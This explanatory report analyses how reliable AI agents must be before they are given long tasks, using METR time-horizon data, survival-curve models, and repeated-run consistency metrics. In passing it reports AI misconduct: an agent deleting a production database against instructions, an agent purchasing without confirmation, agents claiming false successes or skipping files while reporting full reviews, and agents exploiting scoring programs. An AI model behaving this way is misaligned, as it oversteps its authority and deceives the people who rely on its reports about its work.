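# How reliable an AI agent must be before it is trusted with long tasks

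## What reliability means for an agent that works alone

The reliability of an AI agent is the probability that it completes a stated kind of task correctly under stated conditions. People now give agents work that would take a skilled person hours or days, often without watching, and how much they can hand over depends heavily on how reliable the agent must be. On the simplest model of how agents fail, an agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes. This gap raises the questions of how reliability changes as tasks get longer and how anyone could know that an agent has reached a high reliability.

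### Agents and delegation

An AI agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) with tools that let it act, such as a command line, a web browser or access to a company's database. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) describes an agent as running in a loop, in which it takes in an observation, reasons about it, chooses an action and feeds the result into the next round. A chatbot can suggest a fix for a broken program, but the user has to apply it, whereas an agent edits the files, runs the tests, reads the errors and edits again, perhaps hundreds of times, before anyone checks the work.

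Giving such a program a task and leaving it to act is delegation. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) define delegation as a transfer of the authority to carry out a task. They point out that this gives the agent considerable discretion, because an instruction like "fix this code" doesn't specify every step. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) add that delegation done well also transfers responsibility and accountability. Alenezi disagrees, at least for software, where agents may write and review code but the engineer still answers for the outcome. Alenezi's account fits today's agents better. If an agent wipes the wrong database, the loss falls on whoever delegated the job, so that person has reason to want to know beforehand how likely the agent is to fail.

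### Success per task and failure per hour

An agent's reliability depends on the kind of task and the conditions it works under. The same agent might book flights correctly 95 times in 100 but migrate databases correctly only 40 times in 100, and either rate could drop when a tool times out or a user words the request differently.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define reliability more broadly. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, they score agents on consistency between runs, robustness to disturbances, how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its failures, and how much harm the failures do. They keep these measures separate from the success rate because an average hides differences that matter when delegating work. For example, two agents can both succeed on 90% of tasks while one fails on the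 same tenth every time and the other fails at random. Users can avoid giving the first agent the tasks they know it will fail, but they can't do this with the second.

Engineers also state reliability in different units. The strictest safety level for industrial control equipment, SIL 4, can be stated as a limit on the probability that a safety function fails when it is needed. The US Federal Aviation Administration, as Rabanser and colleagues note, aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. With agents, it is easy to confuse a failure rate per task with a failure rate per hour. Suppose two agents both succeed on 99% of their tasks, but one does one-minute jobs and the other does ten-hour jobs. If failures are independent, the first agent has a 45% chance of failing at least one job in an hour of work, while the second fails about once in a thousand hours of work.

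### Task length and the time horizon

Task length is usually measured as the time a skilled human needs for the task. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it has a given predicted success rate, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. Both definitions come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the results page of a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the work, generally with the same instructions the agent gets, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

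The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent runs. METR says this on its results page, and a later note by one of the original study's main authors, METR (2026), lists confusing the two first among common misreadings. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon might need only an hour or two for a ten-hour task. An agent that has been busy for three days doesn't necessarily have a three-day horizon. METR also doesn't count a collection of separate jobs as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. The typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

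Human time is a convenient but uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Human time also depends on who does the task. METR's contractors start each task without prior context, like a new hire, and somebody who already knows the code would often need less time. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. According to the METR note, they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

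An agent with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR's example is GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A delegator who could identify the always-solved tasks in advance would have a far more dependable agent than the horizon suggests, but one who couldn't would get the average success rate. METR also warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean every shorter task can be delegated, since some tasks are worth automating only at 98% success or better.

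### How failures compound

Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail, has two ideas that help in thinking about longer tasks. A survival curve plots the chance that nothing has gone wrong by a given time, so it starts at 100% and falls. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. It climbs for people in old age, and it often drops for a new appliance once the first weeks have exposed any manufacturing defects.

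*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies these ideas to METR's data, using the time a task takes a human in place of clock time. The analogy is a little loose because the curve comes from many separate tasks of different lengths, each marked pass or fail at the end, rather than from recording when an agent goes wrong during one long task.

Ord proposes the simplest model, a constant hazard rate. Like a radioactive atom, an agent would then have a half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. If *T* is that horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is (1/2) raised to the power *t*/*T*. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 80% at one hour becomes 64% at two hours and 41% at four. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would therefore have only a 25% chance of completing two days' work in a row.

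An agent with a ten-hour half-life and a constant hazard has a 6.7% chance of failing in each human-hour of the task. If it works five times as fast as a person, each hour it runs covers five human-hours and carries a 29% chance of failure. An overseer who schedules check-ins by running time should use the 29% figure.

The same arithmetic works with steps in place of hours. If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the task succeeds only if every step does, the chance of finishing is *p* to the power *n*. In Alenezi's example, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step task about 36% of the time. To finish 99% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, making about one error in every 2,000 steps.

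The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never recovers from an error. Alenezi calls the result an upper bound because real errors are correlated and can cascade, but that seems to make it a lower bound instead. Suppose the 5% of steps that fail are all in the same 5% of tasks, say because those tasks involve a programming language the model handles badly. The agent then finishes 95% of tasks instead of 36%. Recovery also raises the completion rate. An agent that catches and repairs half its errors, perhaps by running tests after each change, has an effective error rate of 2.5% per step and finishes 60% of 20-step tasks. Results fall below the formula when steps get harder as the run goes on, for instance because the record of earlier work grows long and confusing, and a success rate measured on isolated steps would not reflect this.

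So *p* to the power *n* is a baseline, and a real agent may do better or worse. Ord likewise treats the constant hazard as roughly true of one set of tasks. He takes its rough fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from their own mistakes.

### Counting in nines

High reliabilities look alike when written as percentages, so engineers count nines. A reliability of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. Going from 90% to 99% leaves whoever cleans up after the agent with one failure where there used to be ten, although the success rate rises by only a tenth.

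On the constant-hazard model, each further nine also divides the length of task the agent can take by about ten. (Ord's printed list gives the same fraction, one seventieth of the 50% horizon, for both 99% and 99.9%. That is a slip, as his formula makes the second about one seven-hundredth.) For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the formula gives:

| Success rate required | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Longest task, in human time |
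|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 200 | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | 100 | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 | 8.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 | 52 seconds |

The lower rows are extrapolations. METR publishes no 99% horizons, because measuring one would take far more tasks, and better ones, than it has.

### Severity, and failures that look like successes

Counting failures gives a badly formatted report the same weight as a deleted database. Severity is how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can undo it. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a production database against explicit instructions, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They calculate risk by multiplying how often an agent breaks a constraint by how severe the breaches are. They leave this risk out of their overall reliability score because,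 if it were averaged in, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still score well.

Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as a property of the task. For example, drafting an email is reversible, but sending it isn't. They want tighter limits on an agent's authority when its actions are irreversible. A 99% success rate may be more than enough for drafting an email but dangerously low for making a financial trade.

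How much harm a failure does also depends on whether the user finds out about it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) separates honest failures, in which the agent admits it could not do the job, from false successes, in which the agent says it did the job but the records show it did not. In a typical false success, an airline agent announces a refund that was never recorded in the database. Of 1,730 failed runs on a customer-service benchmark, Advani classed 36% as false successes, 44% as honest failures and the rest as ambiguous. The share of false successes was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check whether the agent's actions had worked.

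Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and reports 4 of its 10 failures as successes. Its user receives 94 reports of finished work and can't tell from them which 4 are false. If the agent had reported all 10 failures as failures, its success rate would still be 90%, but every report of finished work would be true.

Newer models than Advani's have the same fault. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models review jobs that required reading a set of files, all short enough for the model to take in at once. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files in its report. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects the researchers had planted at about 1.8 times the rate of agents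 that opened every file.

Some false reports have a mundane cause, such as a tool that fails without signalling it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents in this situation made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Agents that were told of the failure reported it honestly. Other false reports come from checking the wrong thing. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), the agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done, but it had put the work on a different branch from the one the user's request was tracking.

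Users are badly placed to catch an agent's failures themselves. When Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users examples of 23 kinds of agent failure, the kinds they rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These ratings are rough, because they are based on short written scenarios and only 14 to 17 people judged each kind. But if they are even roughly right, users who rely on their memory of how an agent has performed will overestimate its reliability, most of all for the most severe kinds of failure.

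## Benchmark data: how success rates fall as tasks get longer

In a benchmark, an agent attempts a fixed set of tasks and a program marks the results, so anyone can see how often the agent succeeds at each task length without relying on users' memories. METR is the main source of this data for long tasks. Ord's half-life model and its rivals are all curves fitted to METR's data.

### How METR measures a time horizon

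*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four filenames. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular dynamics simulation, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. The remaining seven are machine learning research problems, all rated at eight hours.

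METR collected more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, which keeps one very slow contractor from dominating the figure. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times. Each agent attempted every task about eight times in the 2025 study, and does so six times in the procedure METR now describes. Each run either passes or fails, and if a task produces a score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore them.

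METR then fits a log-logistic curve to each agent's passes and failures. If *T* is the agent's 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^*β*). The slope *β* sets how sharply success drops as tasks get longer. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of task length.

METR can use *T* and *β* to calculate the horizon for any success rate *p*, as *T* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*). With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a shallower slope makes that fraction smaller. The same formula gives a 99% or 99.99% horizon even if METR has no observations near it.

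### From two seconds to a working week

In the 2025 study, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, doubling about every seven months. The 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same pace but were four to six times shorter. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to confidently measure horizons at very high success rates, such as 95%.

The gap was wider for some later models. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 11. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the 95% confidence interval for the 50% figure as 110 minutes to 21 hours. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, which raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes and narrowed the interval to between about 3 and 12 hours. The new suite had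 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had human completion times for only five of them.

METR was running out of tasks that agents failed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and warned against taking the number literally. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

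METR published an update with a new task suite that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also warned that the capabilities were getting harder to measure. The new suite includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the old one, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

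If an agent had a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, its 80% horizon would be about 8 hours at the old fivefold ratio, or under 4 hours at the ratio first measured for Opus 4.5. So a delegator who wants it to succeed four times in five should probably hand over a day's work or less, even if it can finish a week's work half the time.

These figures also apply mainly to work that a program can score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research tasks imply 80% horizons more than 30 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates.

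### Three curves

Ord's constant-hazard model needs only the 50% horizon, but it assumes that an agent that hasn't yet failed is as likely to fail in a task's tenth hour as in its first. Hamilton (2026) found this implausible, partly because of a puzzle in cancer research. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a human and lives longer, yet it doesn't get a thousand times as much cancer, probably because large animals evolved better ways of correcting errors. To see whether agents showed anything similar, Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has a shape parameter *k* that lets the hazard rate change over the course of a task.

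| Model | Chance of success on a task of length *t* | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | (1/2)^(*t*/*T*) | The same throughout |
| Weibull | (1/2)^((*t*/*T*)^*k*) | Falls with length if *k* is below 1, rises if *k* is above 1 |
| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^*β*) | Falls with length if *β* is 1 or less |

In all three, *T* is the 50% horizon. With *k* equal to 1, the Weibull model becomes the constant-hazard model.

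Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model and for METR's human contractors. They were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had lower hazard rates at every length, but *k* showed no clear trend as models improved.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He gave little weight to the better fit alone, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains. He was convinced because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model.

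For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard means the agent succeeds more often on tasks longer than the horizon and less often on shorter ones. With a ten-hour horizon and a *k* of 0.6, the agent would complete 35% of twenty-hour tasks, compared with 25% under the constant-hazard model, but only 84% of one-hour tasks, compared with 93%. Anyone who needs high reliability will be choosing tasks well below the 50% horizon, where Ord's revision predicts a lower success rate than the constant-hazard model.

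### Working out a 99% horizon

The table compares the three models for an agent with a ten-hour horizon. The log-logistic column uses a slope of 0.86, which makes the 80% horizon one-fifth of the 50% horizon, as in the 2025 study.

| Success rate required | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 2 h |
| 90% | 1 h 31 min | 26 min | 47 min |
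| 99% | 8.7 min | 31 s | 2.9 min |
| 99.9% | 52 s | 0.7 s | 12 s |

The Weibull figure at 99% comes from setting (1/2)^((*t*/*T*)^0.6) equal to 0.99. Taking logarithms gives (*t*/*T*)^0.6 = 0.0145. Raising both sides to the power 1/0.6 gives *t*/*T* = 0.00086, and 0.00086 of ten hours is 31 seconds. In the constant-hazard model the exponent is 1 instead of 0.6, so *t*/*T* is 0.0145, which gives 8.7 minutes.

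The table exaggerates the effect of the choice of curve family, because its columns differ at 80%. A Weibull with a *k* of 0.7 has the same 50% and 80% horizons as the log-logistic column, and its 99% horizon is 85 seconds, about half the log-logistic's 2.9 minutes. Changing the slope can change the 99% horizon much more. Across Hamilton's range of *k* for leading AI models, the Weibull's 99% horizon runs from 31 seconds at 0.6 to 5.4 minutes at 0.9. With a slope of about 0.58, which the first two figures for Opus 4.5 imply, the log-logistic's 99% horizon would be 14 seconds.

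In all three models, the probability of failing a short task is roughly proportional to a power of the task's length. The exponent is 1 for constant hazard, *k* for the Weibull and *β* for the log-logistic. A tenfold cut in failures therefore requires a task 10 times shorter under constant hazard, about 15 times shorter with a *β* of 0.86, and 46 times shorter with a *k* of 0.6. Each further tenfold cut shortens the task by the same factor again, so a small error in the exponent causes a larger error in task length at higher reliability levels.

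Published comparisons give wider gaps than the table. Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the log-logistic's. Hamilton reports that the Weibull's horizon is 10 times shorter at one success rate and 100 times shorter at another, but he gives both success rates as 99.9%. The tenfold gap is almost certainly for 99%, since it is of the same order of magnitude as Ord's figure and the gap grows with each nine added to the success rate.

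### Why METR's data fit more than one curve

Hamilton compared the Weibull and log-logistic fits using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Each did better for seven of the 14 AI models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

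In a modelling note, METR (2026) ran a harder test. It held back each family of similar tasks in turn, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. A log-logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models predicted best, while the Weibull and METR's usual curve did about equally well. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that sharing the slope helps. This suggests that much of the apparent difference in slope between models is noise, so Opus 4.5's shallow slope may not mean much.

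The curves are hard to tell apart because they are nearly the same where METR has informative data. For the ten-hour agent, the Weibull and log-logistic models predict success on 84% and 88% of one-hour tasks, and on 35% and 36% of twenty-hour tasks. Their predicted failure rates differ more, in relative terms, on three-minute tasks. In a thousand attempts, the constant-hazard model predicts about 3 failures, the log-logistic 10 and the Weibull 28. Telling which prediction is most accurate would take many three-minute tasks, and METR's whole suite had 228 tasks of all lengths. The original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, according to *How to game the METR plot*. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the study's authors said the team had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping acceptable error bars.

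More short tasks would help only if they resembled the longer ones. METR's shortest tasks are single-step questions, and Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates between these and tasks longer than a minute. A 99% horizon of 31 seconds falls on the border between the two groups. The tasks below it test whether a model can pick the right filename, which is poor evidence of whether an agent can reliably make a small change to a working program.

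Failures on easy tasks can also distort the rest of the curve. METR's usual curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there count heavily against a steep slope. This flattens the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. In the METR note, changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. But its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

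METR also mistakenly left in a penalty on steep slopes until March 2026, which flattened the curves. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The mistake may help explain a puzzle that Ord raised about Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was ordinary, so he expected an unusually low *k*, closer to the human value. Hamilton's refit instead gave it much the same *k* as other AI models. If the penalty had widened the published gap between the two horizons, a low *k* was less necessary to explain it.

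### Why the hazard rate seems to fall

The falling hazard comes from comparing pass rates on different tasks, so it doesn't show that any single run becomes safer as it continues. Hamilton nonetheless takes a *k* below 1 to mean that agents "get better over time" and don't accumulate errors as they work, which would be reassuring, if true, to anyone planning to leave an agent running for days.

Differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. METR's GPT-5 agent solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon in all six runs and failed another third in all six. If every run had a 50% chance of success, only about 1 in 32 tasks would have given the same result all six times. The agent's 50% success rate must therefore mostly reflect which tasks it was given, with chance variation between runs playing a smaller part.

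Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar tasks at every length. Familiar tasks have a constant hazard with a half-life of 60 hours, and unfamiliar ones a constant hazard with a half-life of 3 hours. Averaging the two gives a 50% horizon of almost exactly ten hours:

| Task length | Success on familiar tasks | Success on unfamiliar tasks | Average | Constant hazard, ten-hour half-life |
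|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99% | 79% | 89% | 93% |
| 10 hours | 89% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 79% | 1% | 40% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 63% | 0% | 32% | 6% |

Across all tasks, the average chance that a surviving run fails within the hour drops from 11% in the first hour to 3% in the eleventh, although no individual run becomes safer. Almost all the unfamiliar tasks have failed by the eleventh hour, so the runs that remain are nearly all on familiar tasks.

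In this example, the agent's 99% horizon is 5 minutes over all tasks but 52 minutes on familiar ones. Recognising familiar tasks in advance would therefore help the delegator as much as a tenfold increase in the agent's overall horizon. The sorting would have to be very accurate, because letting through one unfamiliar task for every 20 familiar ones could use up much of the 1% allowance for failure.

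METR's real tasks vary in difficulty even when they are the same length. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, the post calculates an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length. On tasks drawn at random, the horizon is about 48 seconds, because the hard ones lower the success rate. METR's own estimate was around 15 minutes.

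The random-draw version is the right one for a delegator who can't judge a task's difficulty, though 48 seconds is probably too low. METR's modelling statistician agreed with the definition but got 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's published ones, partly by treating tasks with measured human times separately from those with guessed times. A wrong guess puts a task among others that are really much longer or shorter, and the post's method counts the error as a difference in difficulty.

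Errors in task length can make the hazard appear to fall even when it doesn't. Long, hard tasks mislabeled as short lower the measured success rate for short tasks, and short, easy tasks mislabeled as long raise it for long tasks. This flattens the fitted curve, as a lower *k* would. Measurement error may therefore explain part of the gap between Hamilton's values of *k* and 1.

If mixing is the main cause, the steepest figures in the worked example are also doubtful. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar tasks, each further nine of reliability eventually divides the horizon by ten, as under constant hazard, rather than by 46, as under the Weibull model. A Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 may fit success rates quite well for tasks of one to twenty hours but be of little use for predicting them on tasks of half a minute.

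### METR's case against publishing 99% horizons

METR gives several practical reasons for stopping at 80%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require far more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. The result would also depend heavily on the method of analysis and on broken tasks. If one task in a hundred had a faulty scoring program, a perfect agent would appear to succeed only 99% of the time, which is right at the threshold.

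But METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. Its formula implies this as long as the slope stays fixed, because doubling *T* then doubles the horizon at every success rate. There is some evidence that the slope stays fixed. The shared-slope curve predicted best in METR's tests, and Hamilton found no tendency for *k* to change as models improved.

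Even if the 50% and 99% horizons grow at the same rate, the length of the 99% horizon remains unknown. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months and the slope never changed, a successor would complete 99% of ten-hour tasks after 22 months under constant hazard, 28 under the log-logistic curve and 37 under the Weibull with a *k* of 0.6. So even if METR is right about the trend, an organisation planning to delegate ten-hour tasks at 99% reliability could be wrong by more than a year about when to start.

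Agents may also fail for reasons that have little to do with task length. In its note, METR observes that AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, so one of its alternative curves caps success at 99.5%. That figure was inspired by research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. All three curves in the worked example approach 100% as tasks get shorter, so each has a 99.9% horizon, however short. A curve capped at 99.5% has no 99.9% horizon, and making the agent better at long tasks wouldn't create one unless it also removed the cause of the easy failures.

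Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. If an agent's success rate is nearly flat across that range, changing the required rate by a percentage point or two could move the horizon from one end of the range to the other. An overseer would then do better to look at the success rates themselves than at a horizon calculated from them.

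### Comparing agents with people

METR's contractors might also fail to meet a 99% success requirement. They succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) in the parts of the 2025 suite with tasks of a minute or more. Instead of requiring a fixed percentage, an employer could compare an agent's success rate with the human rate at each task length to see whether the agent is less reliable than the person who would otherwise do the job.

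Hamilton's human curve suggests what such a comparison might show. If a person and an agent both have a ten-hour horizon, a human *k* of 0.37 implies 74% success on one-hour tasks, against 84% for an agent with a *k* of 0.6. On 40-hour tasks, the person does better, with 31% success against the agent's 20%. Hamilton suggests that people are better at correcting their errors. But people differ in what they know, so their results are a mixture too. A contractor who understands the subject might finish nearly any task in it, while one who doesn't might fail early. These differences could produce the low human *k* even if no one became more careful as the hours passed.

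The human curve also gives reason for caution when extrapolated to very short tasks. Taken literally, it implies that a person with a ten-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks that take about 0.4 seconds or less. Anyone who finds that implausible has reason to doubt the equivalent extrapolation for agents.

METR's contractors are also an unusual standard. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. An agent that matches contractors at every task length could still be much less reliable than an experienced employee. The comparison might be fair for a company deciding whether to replace a freelancer, but it would overstate the agent's reliability for one deciding whether to bypass its senior engineer.

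Critics have also questioned how METR estimates task lengths from human attempts. METR averages the successful times and ignores the failures, so a task that most contractors failed looks shorter than it should. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failures raises agents' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between contractors would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger contractors to harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

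Random errors in the human times bias the 50% horizon in the opposite direction. By the METR note's estimate, 80% of individual contractor times are within about a factor of three of the true length. The tasks that appear longest probably do so partly because someone overestimated their length. According to the note, correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30% and raise their 80% horizons by around 20%, though there may be no change at all.

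Comparing human and agent success rates directly would avoid some of this trouble. If METR labels a two-hour task as a four-hour one, both results shift together and the difference between them stays the same. The comparison would still need enough human attempts at each length, and those are scarcest for the long tasks that people most want to delegate. The January 2026 suite had human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks, so it could support little more than a guess about how often a skilled person finishes a task of eight hours or more.

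## Repeated-run experiments: how consistent agents are and where long runs break

METR runs each agent several times on every task, but it fits a single curve to all the results to estimate the agent's time horizon. Other researchers compare the repeated runs to see how likely an agent is to solve a task again after solving it once. Some also grade every step of a run to find where it went wrong.

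### pass@k and pass^k

Two common scores for repeated runs are pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. Suppose an agent solves a task 80% of the time and its runs are independent. Three runs all succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. All three fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so at least one succeeds 99% of the time. pass@3 is useful to someone who can recognise a correct result and discard the rest, such as a mathematician with a proof checker, while pass^3 is more useful to someone who wants the same job done every night with nobody watching.

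Over a whole set of tasks, both figures depend on how the successes are spread. These three agents all have an average success rate of 80%:

| Agent | At least one of three runs succeeds | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 99% | 51% |
| Always solves 60% of tasks and solves the rest half the time | 95% | 65% |
| Always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the rest | 80% | 80% |

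Raising the average single-attempt success rate to the power k underestimates pass^k, the share of tasks an agent solves in all k attempts, whenever tasks differ in difficulty. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) recount an example in *Beyond pass@1* from τ-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, solved 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks in a single attempt and 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had had a 61% chance of being solved, the eight-attempt figure would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time.

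### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used GAIA's 165 general-assistant questions, which require web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 with known errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the model allowed it. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, deliberate tool failures and changed data formats.

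Their four dimensions of reliability break down into twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome in each run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when formats change; when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration (80% confidence means 80% success); discrimination (more confidence in successes than in failures); the Brier score, which combines the two |
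| Safety | How often the agent keeps to its rules; how serious the breaches are |

The overall score averages the first three dimensions. In late November 2026, overall scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%. The newest models on the site were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so it had no results for GPT-6 Astra or other models with horizons of around a week.

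Outcome consistency is the metric closest to pass^k. If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its runs at a task, its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². Over five runs, all successes or all failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to any task with mixed results, so its scores were the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. The range of 30% to 75% in the original announcement comes from that version, and the corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87.

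An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent and the most accurate one both score 0.84 for consistency. The rate at which two runs of the same task both succeed is more useful to someone delegating a task, and it can be calculated from the consistency score and the accuracy. With five runs per task, the chance that two runs have different outcomes is 0.625 times the gap between the consistency score and 1. Subtracting half of that chance from the accuracy gives the rate at which both runs succeed. The table also uses Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and the pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

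| Agent and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Both of two runs succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate agent, GAIA | 13% | 0.84 | 8% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 63% | 0.60 | 50% | 75% |
| Most accurate agent, GAIA | 79% | 0.84 | 74% | 84% |
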